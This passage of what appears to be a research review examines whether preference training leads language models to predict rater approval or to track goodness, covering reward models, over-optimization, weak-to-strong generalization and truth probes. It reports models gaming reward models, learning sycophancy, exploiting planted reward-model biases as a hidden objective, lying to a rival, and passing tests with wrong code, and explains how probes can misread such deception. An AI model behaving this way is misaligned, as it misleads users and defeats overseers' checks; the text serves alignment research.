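Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when later training favors another motive in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter that allocates work fairly, and others read about dispatchers who choose the cheapest crew. All the models then learned from 8,192 examples in which the right crew under the charter was also the cheapest.

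The examples were therefore ambiguous in the same way as correct ratings of checkable programs. When the researchers tested the models on cases where the charter didn't favor the cheapest crew, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90% of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. Earlier training had determined which rule each model usually followed, even though the later examples fit both rules. The hopeful hypothesis depends on this effect.

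The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases where the dispatcher chose the cheaper crew in violation of the charter. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as much as before, so a developer who only talked to it would probably have missed the change.

Just 2% of the examples could overturn 190 million tokens of documents because the other 98% gave no evidence about which motive to follow, so every example that bore on the choice favored price. The models also received the "correct" crew in each of these examples, whereas a model in reinforcement learning would have to find the higher-scoring choice by chance. The result shows how fragile the protection is once the conflict appears in the data, but it doesn't show how often the conflict would arise in ordinary training.

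Reinforcement learning weakened the early motive even without conflicting examples. With another model, charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34% after ordinary finetuning on ambiguous cases, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning on the same cases without written reasoning. When the model could reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter and then picked the cheaper crew anyway. One possible explanation is that, as in the toy model's race, comparing prices earned full reward sooner because it is easier than applying a charter with several clauses.

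The results from Baines and colleagues support a limited version of "goodness first". When the feedback fits two outcomes equally well, early training can decide which one the model learns, but a small amount of contrary feedback can undo that effect. However, they mostly ran each condition once, and following a charter isn't the same as tracking goodness.

### The same data in two orders

None of these studies gives models the same data in opposite orders and then tests them where approval and goodness differ. Researchers could do this with two sets of programming tasks. In the honesty set, experts have found the hidden faults, and the assistant gets a high score only if its program works or it admits that the program doesn't. In the rater set, hurried raters assign the scores and predictably miss faults in how programs handle repeated payments.

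One group of models would train on the honesty set first, another on the rater set first, and a third on both sets mixed. All three would then write long programs with faults that experts can find but the raters can't. If the honesty-first group is the most honest, early habits persist. If the rater-first group is the most honest, recent training matters more. If all three behave alike, order has little effect, at least for these tasks.

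The researchers would need several runs of each order, since a difference between two single runs could be chance. They should also keep the learning rate constant, because the common practice of lowering it during training would give the first set more influence. Repeating the experiment with different numbers of misjudged programs in the rater set would show how many it takes to override an early habit.

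They should use reinforcement learning as well as finetuning on examples, because the two differed so much in the dispatch experiment. The honesty set could also cover more than programming. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewarding beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved behavior well beyond the areas trained on. A model trained that way before it is trained on the hurried raters' feedback would give the hopeful hypothesis a better chance than one that had only learned to be honest about code.

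## Reward models and what policies inherit from them

In the experiment just proposed, hurried raters score every program. In ordinary training, a reward model usually does the scoring instead. The reward model is trained to predict approval, but the policy that learns from its scores doesn't necessarily predict approval itself.

### From choices to scores

A reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer, which gives a probability for every possible next word, with one that gives a single number, the score. They then fit the scores to the raters' choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. If *D* is the score of output A minus the score of output B, then:

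chance that a rater prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*⁻ᴰ)

Suppose two programs have scores of 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives an 82% chance that a rater prefers the first. The training loss is again the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. If the rater picks the first program, the loss is 0.20 and the update pushes the scores apart. If the rater picks the second, the loss is 1.70 and the update pushes the scores together, more than four times as hard.

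Only differences count, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing. Over many raters, the average loss is lowest when

*D* = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

If nine in ten raters would prefer a tidy billing change that double-charges customers to an ugly one that works, the reward model should score the tidy one about 2.2 higher. The double charge affects the scores only if raters notice it.

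### What reaches the policy

The policy never sees the reward model's weights, only its scores. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the standard formula for what ideal training does with those scores, including the usual penalty for drifting from the starting point:

new probability of an output ∝ starting probability × exp(*β* × score)

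Here ∝ means "is proportional to", and a larger *β* means a weaker penalty. Suppose *β* is 1 and the assistant starts out three times as likely to write the ugly billing change as the tidy one. The score difference of 2.2 multiplies the odds of the tidy version by nine, so the assistant ends up three times as likely to write the tidy one.

But if the longest program in training has fifty lines, the reward model's preference for the tidy change never affects the scores the policy receives, and those scores fit both rules. The policy may well contain the features that the reward model uses, because developers often start both from the same network, as *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* notes. Even so, a single score per program doesn't show which features produced it.

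If developers keep using the reward model after training, though, it can affect which answers users get, whichever rule the policy has learned. In best-of-*n* sampling, the policy writes *n* answers to a request and the user gets the one the reward model scores highest. If the policy writes both versions of the billing change, the user gets the tidy one.

### Averaging the raters

Suppose each rater picks the working program over a faulty one 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The reward model should then score the working program about 0.85 higher. A policy that always chooses the higher score delivers the working program every time, which is better than any of the raters. But if 70% of raters overlook the same double charge, the faulty program scores about 0.85 higher. The policy then delivers the faulty program every time, even though 30% of raters would have caught the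 mistake.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) tested how well random errors average out. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for human raters, and smaller reward models were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. When random noise reversed 33.6% of the labels, the results still improved with more data in nearly the same way, though the fit was slightly looser. Because the noise was random, the experiment doesn't show what happens to errors that raters share.

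Real reward models also disagree with their raters, and it can be hard to tell which is right. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small open-source reward model trained on data that included 160,800 comparisons from Anthropic. In 26% of these pairs, the model gave the higher score to the reply that people had rejected. The researchers had a version of GPT-4 label these pairs for helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4's labels matched the human labels in 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked as people did both before and after training on this data, but in only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked the opposite way both times.

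Some of the human labels may therefore be mistakes that the reward model has averaged out. Or the two AI models may make the same mistakes, for instance because they learned from similar text. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to work out which reply was actually better.

### What reward models reward

Revel and colleagues also had GPT-4 mark each reply for 19 features, such as harmlessness and eloquence, and used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score. Training on the Anthropic data raised the effect of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 points and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The developers wanted harmlessness but had not asked for eloquence, which still raised scores after training. Rewriting replies in a more positive tone also made the reward model more likely to disagree with people.

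*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examined a reward model with about 7 billion parameters using sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into thousands of separate features. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer raised its score, as did telling the user "You're right" and admitting a mistake. Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score, and "I don't know" scored below an irrelevant statement that Paris is the capital of France.

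A commenter found 940 pairs in the training data where only the rejected reply contained a web address, and 199 where only the preferred reply did. The raters may have had good reasons for most of these choices, such as addresses that didn't exist. The reward model seems to have turned this tendency into a general penalty on links, a new error that the raters may not share. However, the model was old and weak, and the tests used short artificial conversations. Another reader doubted that a reward model for a product like ChatGPT would have such crude features.

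A subtler feature is agreement with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, or seeking people's approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing their mistakes. They had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of replies using 23 features, then used those features to predict which reply people preferred. Matching the user's views was among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also tended to prefer truthful replies.

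They then used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model from Claude 2's training. It preferred a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction that included an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the sycophantic reply 45% of the time. The test was severe because the researchers had used another reward model to pick each sycophantic reply from 4,096 attempts. Crowdworkers who couldn't look anything up also became less reliable as the misconceptions got harder.

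The same reward model favored truthful replies more often when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. Its network therefore contained information about truth that its ordinary scores didn't fully reflect. A policy trained from a similar network could contain that information too.

Optimizing against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Best-of-*n* sampling reduced two kinds of sycophancy, though by less than when the request for truth was included. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. But the policy was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so it can't have inherited all of its sycophancy from the reward model's scores.

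More recent work suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than people often assume and varies more with the dataset and the kind of claim. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three sets of human comparisons. For each set, it took the share of pairs where raters preferred the reply that agreed more with the user and subtracted the share where they preferred the reply that agreed less. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. For mistaken moral claims, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena but −2.3 in Community Alignment.

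A reward model can learn too broad a lesson from good ratings. If most users in the data are right, raters who reward correct replies will mostly reward replies that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn from this that agreement itself earns reward. A policy could then inherit sycophancy even though the raters weren't swayed by flattery.

### Values left over from pretraining

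Some of what a reward model rewards comes from the language model it was built on, not from its raters. Christian and colleagues used ten reward models to score every word in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Some were built on Meta's Llama models and others on Google's Gemma. One developer had used the same preference data to train a reward model from each. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom".

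This was part of a wider pattern. Llama reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, while Gemma reward models did so for words about relationships. The original pretrained models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave these words.

They then trained their own pairs of reward models on identical data. The difference shrank during training, but with about 77,000 comparisons it stopped shrinking a third of the way through. Mostly removing the difference took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Qwen models, a third family, still differed from both after 100,000. In another developer's pair, a large difference remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, perhaps because the training method was designed to preserve the original model's language ability.

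If two reward models learn from the same raters and still disagree, at least one of them is predicting something other than those raters' approval. Comparisons of fifty-line programs provide little information about love or freedom, so pretraining can determine the answer where the data leave a question open. However, one-word answers are far from ordinary use, and nobody has shown that these differences would affect the billing change.

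### Over-optimization

Training hard against a reward model can eventually lower the quality that its scores are supposed to measure, which researchers call over-optimization. The classic measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Human labels were too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the raters. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's choices. They then optimized policies against the small models and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true measure of quality.

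They measured how far a policy had moved by *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much its output probabilities differ from where they started. These formulas fitted the change in true score:

best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*a* − *bd*)

reinforcement learning: *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*)

The numbers *a* and *b* depend on the reward model. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, for example, best-of-*n* sampling gains the most at *d* = 2, which means choosing the best of about 150 answers. By *d* = 4 the gain has disappeared, although the small model's score has kept rising. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons a reward model barely beat chance. Penalizing drift had much the same effect as stopping early.

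Simple random noise can't explain the decline. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve. Then the expected true score rises with the reward model's score at a rate of:

variance of true score ÷ (variance of true score + variance of noise)

If the true score and the noise have equal variances, half of every apparent gain is real. That fraction can be small but never negative. The true score can fall only if the noise behaves differently or the reward model's errors follow a pattern that optimization can exploit.

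These were new errors, because the large model's choices were correct by definition. The experiment measures how far a policy can drift from its raters' approval. It does not measure any difference between approval and goodness.

Later work has qualified the finding that true quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimized against a reward model. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores every output too high by the same amount is inaccurate but still ranks them correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm. It also cites an analysis in which true quality can rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favor the outputs that optimization is moving towards.

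Aouad and colleagues asked how much more data helps. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√(the smaller of ln *M* and *K*)

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is how much KL divergence the developers allow. Returns on data are therefore slow. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √ln *M* by only about 40%. The formula fitted their results well, though for the smallest reward models ln *M* without the square root did about as well. They only selected among or reweighted existing outputs, and didn't train a policy. Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh feedback as the policy changes. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), this slows over-optimization, but each round helps less.

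### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the raters' comparisons directly. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but in place of a score it uses the logarithm of how much the policy has raised an output's probability since training began. In its simplest form:

*D* = ln(new probability of A ÷ old probability of A) − ln(new probability of B ÷ old probability of B)

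If training has doubled the policy's probability of producing A and halved its probability of producing B, *D* is ln 4, and the formula gives an 80% chance that a rater prefers A. The policy itself now predicts the approval of the raters who compared the pairs.

DPO's formula only constrains what the policy does on the training pairs, so DPO doesn't have to produce an approval-predicting rule. If the raters judged those pairs correctly, whether the policy learns to predict approval or track goodness again depends on inductive bias.

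*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that DPO and training with a reward model give the same result under ideal conditions, including that the policies and reward models can express the same preferences. In practice the results can differ, as they did in a summarization test. After DPO, GPT-4o preferred a small model's summary to a human-written one 49.7% of the time. The figure was 56.1% when a reward model was trained on the same comparisons and then ranked new summaries for the policy to learn from.

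The paper's preferred explanation is that judging an output is often simpler than producing one. A reward model can learn a simple standard from little data, and the policy then only has to find outputs that meet it. If this is right, a reward model may also make the raters' blind spots easier to learn, since "tidy and passes the tests" is a simpler standard than "never charges anyone twice".

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also described DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's preferences standing in for true quality. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as the length of an answer.

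### Written principles and rubrics

Developers can also have a language model judge outputs against written principles or a rubric, which is a list of grading criteria. The approval then comes from that model and depends on how it interprets the text. A single reward model can combine several sources of approval. Claude 2's reward model learned helpfulness from people's judgments and harmlessness from an AI model's, so its score predicted a mixture of the two.

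A rubric can make up for what a rater doesn't know. If a payments specialist writes "check what happens when a request arrives twice", a capable model judge may find the double charge that a hurried rater would miss. But the judge has its own biases. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list a preference for its own outputs and sensitivity to the order of the answers.

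A rubric can also reward behavior its writers didn't want. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched a list of 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on rubrics that emphasized these values, and compared it with training on rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, the rubrics that emphasized the values had produced inappropriate agreement 2.95 percentage points more often. Values picked at random had effects in both directions. The experiment shows that a well-meant rubric can teach sycophancy, but the effect was small and the researchers chose the values to find it. In a separate test across 14 models, putting a profile of the user before the question, without further training, raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points.

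### Automatic tests

A policy trained with automatic tests may not learn to predict anyone's approval. If a program compares its answers to math problems with the known solutions, the policy scores well by being right. This works only where such a check exists, and the check usually covers only the final answer. As Pan and colleagues explain, a reward given at the end doesn't show which steps earned it, so training can reinforce a faulty argument that happens to reach the right number.

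Software tests are closer to approval, because they contain their writers' beliefs about what could go wrong. The tidy billing change scores higher on them, and the note that comes with the ugly one doesn't affect the score, though it might have persuaded a rater. Fatigue and flattery don't affect tests, and apart from the occasional unreliable one, tests make no random errors. If a test misses a fault once, it will miss it every time, so nearly all the errors tests make are systematic.

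## Experiments with weak, partial or wrong labels

Researchers can't check whether a model tells the truth on questions nobody can answer, so they build a smaller version of the problem. They choose questions whose answers they know, but take the training labels from a less reliable source, such as a small model or a set of tests that misses some faults. Then they test the trained model on questions that this source would label incorrectly. If the model repeats the source's mistakes, it has learned something close to a rule for predicting approval. If it answers correctly, it may have learned to track the truth, or it may just have failed to learn the source's mistakes.

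### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for human raters. They finetuned a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. The largest student was the pretrained version of GPT-4, and the weakest teachers were at about the level of GPT-2. They measured success by

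share of the gap recovered = (student − teacher) ÷ (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when trained on correct labels. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

| Task | Gap recovered by ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Often over 50% for the largest students, but about 25% with the smallest teacher | A "confidence loss", which raised the 25% to nearly 80% |
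| Chess puzzles | Over 40% when teacher and student were close in size, near zero with the smallest teachers | A chain of teachers of increasing size |
| Predicting human preferences between chatbot answers | About 10% | Training first on the text of the answers, which added roughly 10–20 points |

The confidence loss rewards the student for being sure of its own predictions, even when they contradict the teacher's labels.

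Students beat their teachers in almost every setting. They did worst at predicting human preferences, which is what reward models are trained to do. The labels treated as correct for that task recorded only human approval, so even a perfect score would not have shown that the student tracked anything else.

### How many mistakes the students copied

A student can beat its teacher while copying most of the teacher's mistakes. On yes-or-no questions, let *a* be the teacher's accuracy, *c* the share of its correct labels that the student repeats, and *e* the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. Then:

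student's accuracy = *ac* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*)

student's agreement with the teacher = *ac* + (1 − *a*)*e*

Suppose the teacher is right 70% of the time, and the student repeats 95% of its correct labels and 60% of its mistakes. The student is then right 78.5% of the time.

A student that always gave the right answer would agree with its teacher exactly as often as the teacher was right. Burns and colleagues often found noticeably higher agreement than that, so the students must have copied some mistakes. The confidence loss reduced the copying. In the few settings where it worked best, agreement fell below the student's own accuracy. By the formulas, this happens only if *e* is less than one half, which means those students copied fewer than half of their teachers' mistakes.

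The copying also took time. When the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the data once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap on the language tasks and 5 more on human preferences, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, ordinary training should teach the student to imitate its teacher perfectly.

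Surprisingly, larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. This could mean that larger models tend more strongly towards the truth, or that one pretrained model's errors are hard for another to learn. To test how much the kind of error matters, the researchers held the number of wrong labels fixed and changed which labels were wrong. When the wrong labels were random, students became far more accurate than the labels. When a student could reproduce its teacher's predictions from the same features, it hardly improved on the teacher.

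In the most extreme version, a sentence added to every prompt gave away the teacher's answer. The share of the gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2% without the confidence loss, and from about 80% to 4.6% with it. Copying a stated answer is much easier than predicting a rater, so this exaggerates the danger. But it shows that whatever tendency the students had towards the truth didn't stop them from copying the teacher's mistakes once those were easy to learn, as expected from the earlier argument about systematic errors.

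Later theory mostly supports this reading. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) credits this inequality to Charikar and colleagues:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − *ε*)

The misfit is how much the student's predictions differ from the teacher's labels, and *ε* is a correction term. If the student can reproduce every label, the misfit is zero and the inequality doesn't guarantee any improvement. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three other explanations from earlier work, none of which requires a preference for truth: the student can represent more than the teacher, its training penalizes complexity more heavily, or training stops before it learns the teacher's errors.

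The original result is also fragile when the data changes between training and testing. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) found in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the student worse than its teachers in this setting. To fix this, they had the student learn how much weight to give each of several teachers. This method beat the alternatives by over 30% on the changed data, in tasks that included preference alignment. A coding assistant faces this kind of shift when it moves from fifty-line programs to 3,000-line changes.

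Some newer methods avoid copying the teacher's whole behavior. *Allspark* (2026) describes one that rewards the strong model according to how much reinforcement learning changed the weak model's probability of an output:

reward = ln(weak model's probability after training ÷ its probability before)

If the weak model overrated an output equally before and after training, that output gets a reward of zero, so the model's old mistakes cancel. Any mistakes it learned from its own grader during training are still passed on.

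### Training on easy cases

Developers can also avoid a judge's mistakes by leaving out the cases the judge gets wrong. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, trained models on easy questions with correct answers and tested them on hard ones. The questions ranged from third-grade science to college-level subjects, and the models had between 7 and 70 billion parameters. They calculated:

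(score after easy training − score with no training) ÷ (score after hard training − score with no training)

All three scores are for hard questions. The result was usually between 70% and 100%, so easy examples were nearly as useful as hard ones. Hase and colleagues suggest that examples of any difficulty bring out knowledge the model already has.

Training on easy examples worked less well in chess. Burns and colleagues trained models on puzzles that people find easy, and on puzzles rated above 2000 these models did about as well as untrained ones or slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels, according to how models perform on them. Models generalized worse as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether they were trained on the easier or the harder questions. This conflicts less with the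 results of Hase and colleagues than it seems to, because they mostly sorted questions by human difficulty and had warned that large gaps might weaken the effect.

*Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) suggests the same for on-policy distillation, in which a model writes its own answers and learns from a teacher model's assessment of them. Training only on grade-school problems, or only on very hard ones, generally gave worse results than training on a varied mixture.

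These experiments show how well a model's skill carries over to harder cases, and a goodness-tracking assistant would also need this kind of generalization. They don't show which rule the model learned. Experts know the answers to the hard questions, so a model that predicts experts' answers gets the same score as one that tracks the truth.

### When correct labels teach a third rule

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, designed tests to distinguish between rules that give the same answers on easy cases. They trained reward models based on LLaMA, with up to 30 billion parameters, to pick the response that better followed an instruction, then tested the models on 69 combinations of training and test data.

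A model trained only on Python problems judged answers about American history with 84% accuracy, which suggested that it had learned what following an instruction means. But when some tests included a reason to disobey, models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred the disobedient answer. In a simplified example, the instruction is to name an animal that barks without using all capitals, even though an answer in capitals would earn $100. The models also favored common misconceptions, and preferred accurate answers when the instruction explicitly asked for inaccurate ones.

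The models seem to have learned to recognise what a typical person on the internet would write. Across all the tests, the largest model chose the response that followed the instruction 66% of the time, and the response that the pretrained model found more probable 70% of the time. The training labels fitted the intended rule well, but pretraining apparently made a different rule easier to learn.

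On the fifteen hardest combinations, a perfect method could have gained about 48 points over the rule that picks the more probable response. Ordinary finetuning gained 4. The best method, which scores responses by a direction in the network's internal activations, gained 12 but was close to or below chance on six of the fifteen. Larger models generalized better to unfamiliar subjects but were no better, on average, on the tests designed to expose a wrong rule. The largest model tested is small by current standards, so these figures are weak evidence of how often a 2026 reward model would fail.

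### Reading the truth from a model that gives wrong answers

A model that has learned to repeat a judge's mistakes may still represent the truth. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained 96 models, with up to 12 billion parameters, to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained Bob. In one of their twelve datasets, for example, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he calls 41 + 27 = 78 true.

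They then trained linear probes on the models' activations in Alice's prompts and applied them to Bob's. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a random true statement a higher score than a random false one, where guessing scores 0.5. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the gap between truthful and untruthful contexts. When they trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it scored 0.79. On those questions, probes for Bob's own answers scored 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87, so the transferred probe recovered about 75% of that gap.

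The result depended on the layer probed. Probes in middle layers usually tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked what the model was about to say. Mallen and colleagues point out that a probe could do either because "the statement is true" and "the model will say it is true" are the same label on Alice's prompts. The overlap between approval and goodness therefore also affects the probes used to detect it.

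*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how badly a probe can mislead when it is trained only on cases where the truth is also the answer the task calls for. In a simple game, the prompt gives a model a secret value of 0 or 1, and the model should tell it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. After reinforcement learning, a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model lied to the rival every time. A probe trained only on conversations with the ally scored 0.006 for truth at the last layer when tested on conversations with the rival, so it ranked almost every pair backwards. The same probe scored 0.994 at detecting the answer the game calls for. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 for truth.

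Doing well on cases people can check doesn't guarantee that a probe measures truth. In a related test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, two probes got every new ally conversation right, but on the same rival conversations, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

Jayabahu's remedy is hard to apply to cases that people can't check, because it requires correct labels for cases where the model lies. The better probe also had about twice as many training examples. Since the prompt states the secret, the probe may have found only a stored copy of the input. When the model had to infer the value, none of the training methods made it lie reliably.

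Probes can still work on larger models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced an earlier deception probe on Llama 3.3 70B, with an AUROC of 0.963 on role-playing scenarios. The probe's training data contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be dishonest. However, the probe detects deception, so it wouldn't flag a model that sincerely repeats a rater's mistake.

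Other researchers try to get the model to reveal hidden knowledge in words. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact, such as the user's gender, while denying that they knew it. The most effective way to elicit the fact was to write the beginning of a revealing answer and let the model finish it. Researchers deliberately trained the gap between knowledge and answers in both these models and the quirky models. The experiments therefore show that such a gap is possible and that people can sometimes uncover the hidden knowledge, but they can't show how often human feedback produces such a gap.

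### When every measurement looks good

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the ELK report's imaginary vault into a dataset. Short Python programs describe a robber and a protector acting on a vault with a diamond in it. Three measurements check whether something in the vault is shiny, whether something is hard, and whether the vault's description contains the word "Diamond". A robber can fake the hardness result by swapping the diamond for an equally hard rock, and other lines of code can fake the other two.

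The researchers gave a model some trusted programs, whose three measurements were always right, and many untrusted ones, whose measurements were sometimes all wrong together. The task was to separate real successes from fake ones without correct labels for the untrusted programs. Another of their four datasets closely resembles the coding assistant case. Its trusted examples are functions of at most four lines, and its fake successes are longer functions that pass every test but are wrong. For example, a function that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass if the tests are 1 + 1 and 2 + 2.

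Roger and colleagues tried several ways to use what a model had learned from predicting the measurements. One method trains a probe to recognise signs of interference, using programs where the measurements disagree, since something has probably interfered with at least one of them. The probe could then flag a case where interference had falsified all three measurements. This method did best on a dataset of stories about AI systems with profit targets, but was still far from perfect. On that dataset, some probes trained only on trusted stories did worse than chance, so they tended to rate fake successes above real ones.

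Four methods beat simple baselines on the diamond programs. On the functions, none came close to training on correct labels. The researchers blame this mainly on the model, which had 2 billion parameters and was poor at predicting both the test results and whether a function was correct. A current coding model would be a much fairer test, because a method that draws on a model's knowledge can't work if the model doesn't have it.

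### Designs that would remove the doubts

Suppose a strong coding model trained on hurried raters' verdicts correctly rejects the billing change with the double charge. To find out whether the raters' mistakes were too hard to learn, researchers could train a copy of the model only to predict the raters' verdicts, with as much data as it needs. If the copy can't predict their mistakes on new programs, the original model's success is little evidence about which rule training favors. If it can, the researchers could compare training on two sets of labels with the same number of mistakes, one with predictable mistakes and one with random ones. A model that tracks the truth equally well after training on either set would be much better evidence that training favors truth over approval than a model that is merely more accurate than its raters.

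To copy a judge's mistakes, a model must also be able to predict them. GPT-4's pretraining taught it to predict people but not small language models, which is one reason Burns and colleagues think their results may be too optimistic. They suggest using third-graders as teachers. Before any feedback training, researchers could test how well the model predicts such a judge's verdicts. They could then give one of two copies of the model many examples of the judge's past work and train both on the same new labels. If the copy given the examples repeats more of the judge's mistakes, the extra information about the judge caused the difference. The experiments in the next section change what a model believes about its grader more directly.

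Pretraining text may also already contain the right answers, which would make the truth unusually easy to bring out. To test this, Burns and colleagues trained two image models, both pretrained without labels, on labels from an older classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. The two models reached 60.7% and 64.2% accuracy, recovering 58% and 42% of the gap, so a student can beat its teacher even when the answers weren't in its pretraining data. The same test for a coding model would need kinds of faults that nobody has described in writing.

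Nearly all the labels in these experiments concern facts. Burns and colleagues included some ethics questions, but the correct labels for those are themselves human verdicts. For a case like the six-screen cancellation page, researchers could train a model on raters' quick verdicts, then test it against the same raters' verdicts after they had read customers' complaints and argued with one another. People could still dispute the later verdicts, but the test would show whether the model follows its raters' first reactions or the values they hold after reflection.

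Most of these models learned from fixed sets of labels. Researchers should also train a policy against the resulting reward model and check the policy's outputs, because a reward model used this way has to generalize well even in the worst case, as Clymer and colleagues warn.

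## Experiments that change what a model believes its grader rewards

A model needs beliefs about its grader to predict what the grader will approve, in the sense that it answers and acts as though certain things about the grader were true. While it believes that graders reward what its developers want, predicting the grader and doing what the developers want lead to the same behavior. If researchers change only that belief, the two should lead to different behavior.

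Suppose the coding assistant comes to believe that its grader sends every payment request twice and checks what the customer paid. An assistant that predicts approval would switch from the tidy billing change to the ugly one that works. An assistant that tracks goodness would deliver the ugly one both before and after its belief changed. An assistant with a bundle of habits would deliver the tidy one both times, because its habits don't depend on beliefs about the grader. So a change in behavior is evidence that a model follows its grader, but a model whose behavior stays the same may be either tracking goodness or acting from habit.

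### A model that learned about reward models

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer. *Diff Mining* (2026), which analyzes the same model, lists some of these beliefs. Two examples are that reward models give recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even where it makes no sense, and that they prefer Spanish answers that contain a color word.

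The model learned these claims through synthetic document finetuning, or training on invented documents that treat a claim as true. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit many of the supposed biases but left others out of this training. The model also exploited the ones they left out, including the one about Spanish.

Habits can't easily explain this, because a habit of adding chocolate to recipes wouldn't lead a model to use color words in Spanish. The model seems to have learned to do whatever it believed reward models like. But the researchers deliberately built this aim into it, so the experiment shows that a model can work this way but doesn't show that ordinary training produces such models.

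### Setting the grader against someone else

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, used synthetic documents to change what models believed their grader rewards. These models had not been trained to exploit such beliefs. The researchers measured reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The definition covers seeking reward both as an end in itself (terminal) and as a means to another goal (instrumental).

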